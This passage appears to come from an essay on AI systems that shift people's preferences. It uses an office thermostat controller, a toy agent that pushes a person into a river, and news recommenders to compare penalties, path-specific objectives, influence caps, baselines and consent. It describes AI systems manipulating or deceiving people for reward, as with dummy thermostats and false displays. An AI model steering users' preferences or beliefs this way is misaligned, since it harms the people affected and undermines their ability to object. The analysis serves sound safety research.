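As she gets used to the room, the first term shrinks to zero. The temperature stops falling at 23 − 1/(2*w*) °C, where a further reduction would add as much to the second term as it saved in heating. The room settles at 22.5 °C with a weight of 1, 21 °C with a weight of 0.25, and 18 °C with a weight of 0.1. A controller with a longer horizon reaches the same temperature sooner. The penalty therefore limits both deliberate influence and accidental drift, but only if somebody chooses a large enough weight.

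### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use diagrams like those of Everitt and colleagues to cut the path from a system's decisions, through people's preferences, to its reward. They call part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. People's preferences are a typical case. The designers calculate the reward as if the delicate part had developed in some default way regardless of what the system did, while everything else responds to the system's actions as usual.

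In their example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. The long way earns 1 point. Pushing the person into a river and then taking the short path earns 10, so ordinary training produces an agent that pushes. Under the new objective, the designers score the short path as if the person were still standing on it, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because the objective lets it respond to the change but gives it no incentive to cause it.

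The designers can get the default by simulating what a trusted policy would have done to the person, writing a rule for how people tend to change on their own, or holding the preferences fixed.

Suppose the office controller measures Ruth's habit level in each period and plans as if that level will never change. Its plans then gain nothing from making her easier to satisfy, so the best setting is half a degree below her habit level, however many periods remain. An ordinary controller with ten periods left would choose 2.75 °C below. Unlike a controller with a short horizon, this one would still preheat an empty office, because the walls and the air are not delicate and its plans still account for how heating changes them.

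But her preferences would still drift as they did under the one-period controller, because each plan starts from a new measurement. Always using her October preference would stop the drift, as with Everitt and colleagues' fixed model.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They tested their method on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues built. All three defaults slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. People likewise get used to whatever room they sit in, so thermal habits are not stable in this sense.

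The method is also difficult to check on real people. For effects over more than one step, designers cannot determine the quantity they want to maximize from experiments alone. They would need to observe Ruth after months of working in the cooler room, but with habits that had developed as if she hadn't worked there, so they have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

### Capping the total

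Kanwal and Tran propose a limit that applies whether or not the system has an incentive to change anyone. They compare the person's expected preferences under the proposed policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

In this formula, θₜ is the person's preference state at step *t*, E is the average over the ways things might turn out, and *d* is a measure of distance. For Ruth, θₜ is her habit level and *d* is a difference in degrees. The policy is allowed only if:

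Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δₘₐₓ at every step

*B* is the influence budget for the whole period, and δₘₐₓ is the limit for any one step.

Suppose the baseline is the old thermostat, which would have kept the office and Ruth's habit level at 23 °C, and δₘₐₓ is 1 °C. The controller can then lower her habit level to 22 °C but no further. It still saves money on every degree, so it will tend to use the whole allowance.

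How much of the budget *B* a change uses depends on both its size and how long it lasts. If Ruth's habit level stays 1 °C from the baseline, she uses up a budget of 10 in ten periods. A gap of 0.5 °C for twenty periods uses the same amount as a gap of 5 °C for two. Any permanent change, however small, will eventually exceed the budget if the designers keep counting it.

The formula has two problems. Kanwal and Tran intend δₘₐₓ to limit how fast preferences shift, but as written it limits their distance from the baseline. The rule would allow a single period at 21 °C to lower Ruth's habit level from 23 °C to 22 °C in one step. To limit speed, designers would have to cap how much the gap can grow from one step to the next. The formula also compares average habit levels, so if a policy were equally likely to move Ruth 2 °C up or 2 °C down, the measured influence would be zero. Designers could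 correct this by averaging the distances from the baseline.

The methods differ further when Ruth's life outside the office changes. Suppose she moves to a colder flat, which keeps her favourite temperature at 20.5 °C whatever the office temperature is.

| Limit on the controller | Final office temperature if she adapts only to the office | Final office temperature if home keeps her favourite at 20.5 °C |
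|---|---|---|
| None | 18 °C | 20 °C |
| Penalty based on her October preference, weight 1 | 22.5 °C | 21.5 °C |
| No reward for influence, preference measured every period | 18 °C | 20 °C |
| No reward for influence, October preference kept | 22.5 °C | 22.5 °C |
| Cap of 1 °C from the old thermostat's course | 22 °C | 20 °C |

(For the cap, *B* is large enough not to matter.)

Using Ruth's October preference protects her from the controller's influence, but it also makes the office too warm for her once her preference has changed for reasons unrelated to the controller. The cap does well in both columns because the example specifies how her preferences would have developed under the old thermostat, which designers would rarely know. They could estimate the average preference by leaving one floor on the old thermostat, but not Ruth's own.

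All these limits also depend on what the designers measure. If they track only habit levels, they won't count a display that falsely rates the room as "Good" as influence.

### No room without a temperature

Each method compares Ruth with some reference, such as her starting preferences, a default or a baseline policy. We can at least imagine a person whom no film recommender has influenced. But a room is always at some temperature, and people adapt to it. Turning the heating off would get Ruth used to the cold, and leaving the old thermostat running would keep her used to 23 °C.

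Earlier temperatures had shaped her October preference too. Parkinson and colleagues face this problem with air-conditioned offices. They find it hard to recommend temperatures based on the occupants' votes, because the occupants were already "adapted to overcooling".

What counts as normal has also changed over time. Hellwig, Teli and Boerstra (2020), in *The potential of the adaptive thermal comfort concept*, report that in 1935 the German health authority recommended winter room temperatures of 17.5 to 18.5 °C and regarded anything above 21 °C as overheated. A recent project measured an average of 22.4 °C in 50 flats in German passive houses, which are very well insulated and need little heating. The first figure is official advice and the second is a measurement, so the difference is only a rough estimate of how far tastes have moved. But a cap of 1 °C around 18 °C would allow habit levels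 from 17 to 19 °C, and the same cap around 22.4 °C would allow 21.4 to 23.4 °C, so a controller could not satisfy both limits.

In a survey that Hellwig and colleagues cite, 50% to 68% of passive house residents found their bedroom too warm just after moving in, compared with 45% after six months and 35% after three years. If designers had taken their baseline of residents' preferences in the third year, the building would probably have already influenced it.

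Defenders of baselines can reply that measuring influence doesn't require an uninfluenced preference. The new controller's effect on Ruth is the difference between what she prefers under it and what she would have preferred under the old one, and an experiment can average that difference across people. This correctly answers the objection that influence is impossible to measure. But it counts the old thermostat's influence on her as zero. It also lets small changes add up. If the designers reset the baseline every year to whatever people then like, a cap of 1 °C a year allows a shift of 5 °C in five years.

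Another reply is to use a reference in which nobody is trying to influence preferences. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations for this. The office equivalent would be a thermostat that picked temperatures at random, but somebody would have to choose the range. Random settings between 18 and 26 °C would get Ruth used to about 22 °C, and settings between 16 and 22 °C would get her used to about 19 °C. A random selection of films likewise depends on what is in the catalogue.

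A better reference might be the temperature Ruth would choose if she had her own dial. Her past would still affect her preference, as it seems to have for the newcomers in Southampton, but nobody else would be deciding what to get her used to. In the chamber experiments, people from different climates chose similar temperatures, which suggests that history may not affect this choice very much. This reference would be harder to apply to twenty people who share a room.

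People could also agree on a baseline. Kanwal and Tran let it vary with the context. In some settings it may be minimal intervention, while for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They leave open who should choose it. In the office, the staff could agree on a reference schedule, perhaps 22 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer, after hearing that people tend to get used to whatever temperatures they choose. The controller's influence would then be how far it departs from that schedule.

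Agreement provides a reference that people have reasons to accept and can later revise, though it does not reveal what Ruth would have liked in a world without heating systems. The staff who agree have adapted to their present office, and newcomers have had no say, so the agreement needs an expiry date and should count recent arrivals' votes separately. Agreement still seems the most promising reply, because it treats the choice of baseline as a decision for which somebody is responsible. Such decisions easily go unnoticed. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare the histories of ad blockers, recommenders, automated financial advisers and spam filters, and find that defaults and technical standards repeatedly settled questions that users could have disputed. A baseline setpoint in a controller's code could settle the choice of baseline in the same way.

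### Shifting the setpoint on purpose

If every setpoint changes people, a building owner might as well choose one that changes them for the better. Parkinson and colleagues propose something close to this when they recommend summer setpoints of 24 to 27 °C. Offices in the United States and Australia typically stay at about 22 °C all year, although by ASHRAE's standard people in light summer clothes should be comfortable at up to 27 °C in moderate humidity and still air. Parkinson and colleagues expect a sudden jump of up to 5 °C to bring complaints, so they suggest changing the setpoint in small steps over a couple of weeks, in the direction of the weather outside, to give people time to adapt.

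In simulations of a standard office building in three American cities, each 1 °C added to the range between the heating and cooling setpoints saved roughly 7% to 15% of the annual energy for heating, cooling and ventilation. If each degree saved the same proportion of the remaining energy use, widening the range by 3 °C would save between 20% and 39%.

In the over-cooled American government offices, a warmer setpoint would also immediately help the many occupants who felt too cold, whether or not they adapted. A constant 22 °C shapes people's preferences too, so keeping it is no more neutral than changing it. This makes the proposal much easier to defend than a plan to disturb people whom nobody had influenced before.

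For health reasons, Hellwig and colleagues also suggest planned exposure to temperatures slightly outside the comfort range, so that people don't adapt to a narrow one. They cite research in which mild cold increased the energy people burned and short-term acclimatization to cold improved insulin sensitivity in patients with type 2 diabetes. These findings support cooler rooms in winter but not warmer rooms in summer, and short experiments on patients are weak evidence about the effects of years in an office.

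Nobody has shown that two weeks is long enough for people to get used to a warmer room. Suppose staff are used to 22 °C and the room warms by 0.3 °C on each of ten working days, reaching 25 °C. If the temperature they are used to moves halfway to the room temperature each day, it will be 0.6 °C behind after the last step. If it moves a tenth of the way each day, it will be almost 2 °C behind. If it moves a tenth of the way each month, it will be nearly 3 °C behind, and any lack of complaints will have a cause other than people getting used to the warmth.

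One such cause could be that they have not noticed, which raises the problem of consent. Complaining is one of the few ways office workers can object to a temperature. Nobody loses anything if small steps prevent complaints by preventing discomfort, but the method weakens the staff's ability to object if it works because nobody can tell when to complain. Announcing the plan would help separate these explanations, although the announcement itself could make people feel warmer, as it did in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

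Japan's Cool Biz campaign shows that an owner need not hide the change. In 2005 the government promoted cooling setpoints of 28 °C and relaxed its own dress code to set an example. The change was sudden and public, and lighter clothing gave people a practical way to cope.

The discomfort would also fall unequally. Suppose one colleague likes 21 °C best, another likes 26 °C, and each person's discomfort is the square of the difference between the room temperature and the one they prefer. A room at 22 °C gives them 1 and 16 units of discomfort, and a room at 25 °C gives them 16 and 1. The total is 17 in both cases, so the average vote could stay the same while most of the discomfort moved from one person to the other. People who cannot change their clothes or their work to suit the room are likely to be worst off.

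Whoever pays the energy bill keeps the money saved, and everyone shares the climate benefit, but only the people in the room have to put up with the heat. The owner has some reason to care about them, because wages are far larger than energy bills, so even a small loss of output could cancel the savings. Parkinson and colleagues cite newer research that finds steady performance across roughly the range of temperatures people can adapt to. This finding reassures the employer, but it doesn't compensate employees who work just as well while feeling too warm.

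### Thermostats that do nothing

Some building operators have tried to manage complaints without changing the temperature. In 2003 ACHR News, a trade paper for the heating and cooling industry, asked its online readers whether they had ever installed a dummy thermostat, one with no connection to the heating or cooling. Of the 70 who replied, 51 said yes. The survey was informal, and people with a story to tell were probably more likely to answer, so it shows that the practice existed but not how common it was. Expert estimates vary too widely to settle that. PLANSPONSOR's *Thermostats Give Office Workers "Cold Shoulder"* (2003), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, cites one expert who estimated that as many as 90% of office thermostats were fake and others who put the figure at about 2%.

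The installers' accounts are more informative. One described a shop employee who always complained of being hot. He and his colleagues gave her a thermostat with an air line that ended inside a steel beam. It hissed when she adjusted it, and she never complained again. Another installer put a dummy thermostat beside the real one in a renovated office and gave the floor manager the key, and the service calls stopped.

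These accounts show that complaints stopped, not that people became comfortable. Someone who thinks she can adjust the temperature has no reason to call the engineers, even if she is still hot. Believing they can control the temperature may make some people feel cooler, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but an engineer interviewed by ACHR News said that people eventually realize a thermostat is fake. He also warned that a fake thermostat can hide a real fault. If badly adjusted vents leave cold air around people's feet, their complaints can help engineers find the problem.

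A dummy thermostat hardly changes Ruth's preferences. The room temperature and her habit level follow the same course as before, so the penalty and the budget would both record zero. But she now has a false belief about who controls the temperature. The same problem arises with a screen that shows 25 °C in a room at 27 °C. Kanwal and Tran have a separate rule for such cases, under which a system must not increase the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. A dummy thermostat breaks that rule, but a gradual setpoint shift can comply with it, provided that a display shows the true temperature.

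### What would make influence acceptable

The main moral difference between the dummy thermostat and the setpoint shift is that only the shift could still work if staff were told about it. The thermostat would stop working if the manager put up a notice explaining that it was fake, but people told that the office would warm by 3 °C over the summer would still get used to it. A disclosure should also cover the effect on people, since staff might want to know that after a winter at 23 °C, their own flats could feel cold.

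Disclosure isn't enough, since an employer could openly announce a miserable 16 °C. Staff also need a real way to refuse, and without one, people invent their own. Smithsonian magazine's *The Things People Do To Foil Energy-Saving Buildings* describes tricks such as putting ice lollies on thermostats to turn on the heating. These tricks also give the controller false data and let one person overheat everybody else.

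In a shared room, nobody can refuse the temperature for themselves alone, so a real means of refusal has to combine personal devices with a vote on the setpoint. But the devices could weaken the vote. Gamba and colleagues found that, over the history of spam filters, people's inboxes improved a great deal while the organized capacity to challenge how filtering worked collapsed. They acknowledge that better classifiers explain part of this history. Similarly, if every desk had a good fan, fewer people might come to meetings about the setpoint, and the staff could lose their say over the controller's purpose.

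A manager can restore a room's old temperature in an afternoon, but cannot restore the occupants' old preferences that quickly. In the Chinese survey, people got used to heated homes much faster than to unheated ones. If that pattern holds in offices, a shift that saves energy will be easier to undo than one that gets people used to more heating or cooling. Reversibility matters most when nobody is sure that the change is good. It should not be required of all influence, because learning to read is practically irreversible and few people regret it.

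Widening the range of temperatures people tolerate should be easier to justify than changing the temperature they like best. If Ruth's favourite falls from 23 °C to 21 °C, her home at 23 °C becomes less comfortable for her. If her favourite stays at 23 °C and she minds other temperatures less, no temperature becomes less comfortable for her, although she may be uncomfortable while she adapts.

### Approval before and after

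It seems natural to require that people approve of a change. Kanwal and Tran propose judging the whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end and allowing a policy only if dissatisfaction stays below some limit.

But the change may have produced the approval, which is the weakness of final reward in Daniel's case. In the habit model, Ruth would approve of having moved to 18 °C once she had adapted to it, and she would equally approve of 26 °C or any other temperature she had adapted to, so her approval can't help anyone choose between them. Real people adapt less completely, so their later approval is somewhat informative, but least so when the influence has been most effective.

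Approval beforehand avoids this defect. It would have protected Bob, who disliked conspiracy theories until a recommender converted him. But people may not know what a change will be like, and requiring their approval would block some good changes, such as an acquired taste for difficult music. Earlier influence may also have shaped the preferences they judge by. And if the controller asks for approval one step at a time, Ruth could agree to 25 trivial steps of 0.2 °C and end up at 18 °C. She should therefore approve the final temperature as well as the next step.

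Requiring approval both before and after excludes changes that people would have refused and changes that they come to regret. A company could make the later vote more informative by having half of the staff spend one summer at 22 °C and the next at 25 °C, while the other half does the reverse. If each group then voted to keep whichever temperature came second, the votes would mostly reflect adaptation. If both groups voted for 25 °C, getting used to the latest temperature could not explain the result. Before voting, the staff should hear how much money the change saved and who received it, since approval that depends on not knowing this means little.

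### Purposes people share

Influence is easier to accept when it serves something the person cares about. ACHR News' *Study Says Majority of Workers Are Willing to Sacrifice Comfort* (2009) reports a survey in which 69% of office workers said they would give up their ideal temperature to help their company save energy. This is encouraging for the setpoint proposal, but respondents could say yes without having to give anything up, and nearly a third still did not. Workers who agree to put up with a warmer room also haven't agreed to have their preferences changed so that they like it.

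The controller's objective has to match the purpose stated in the notice to staff. Staff may agree to a warmer office to help the climate, while the controller minimizes the electricity bill. If the cheapest electricity comes from coal, the controller will use more of it, which is not what the staff agreed to. Sharing the savings with the people who bear the discomfort would test the owner's motives, because an owner who then lost interest in the plan was probably not pursuing it for the climate.

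No single condition is enough, and some matter more than others. A system that deliberately shifts people's preferences should always tell them and give them a real way to refuse, because without both they cannot use the other safeguards. Prior approval matters more when the change is larger or harder to undo. A shared purpose can justify asking people to accept some discomfort, but it does not justify hiding the discomfort from them.

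In April, the manager of the example office could announce a plan to raise the temperature from 22 °C to 25 °C by July, relax the dress code, display the true temperature and hold a vote. If 14 of the 20 staff agreed, the other six would still have to sit in the warmer room. Hellwig and colleagues report that people with a local fan are equally comfortable in a room about 2 to 3 °C warmer. A fan on each desk would therefore offset most of the change for a typical objector, but not for someone who already found 22 °C too warm.
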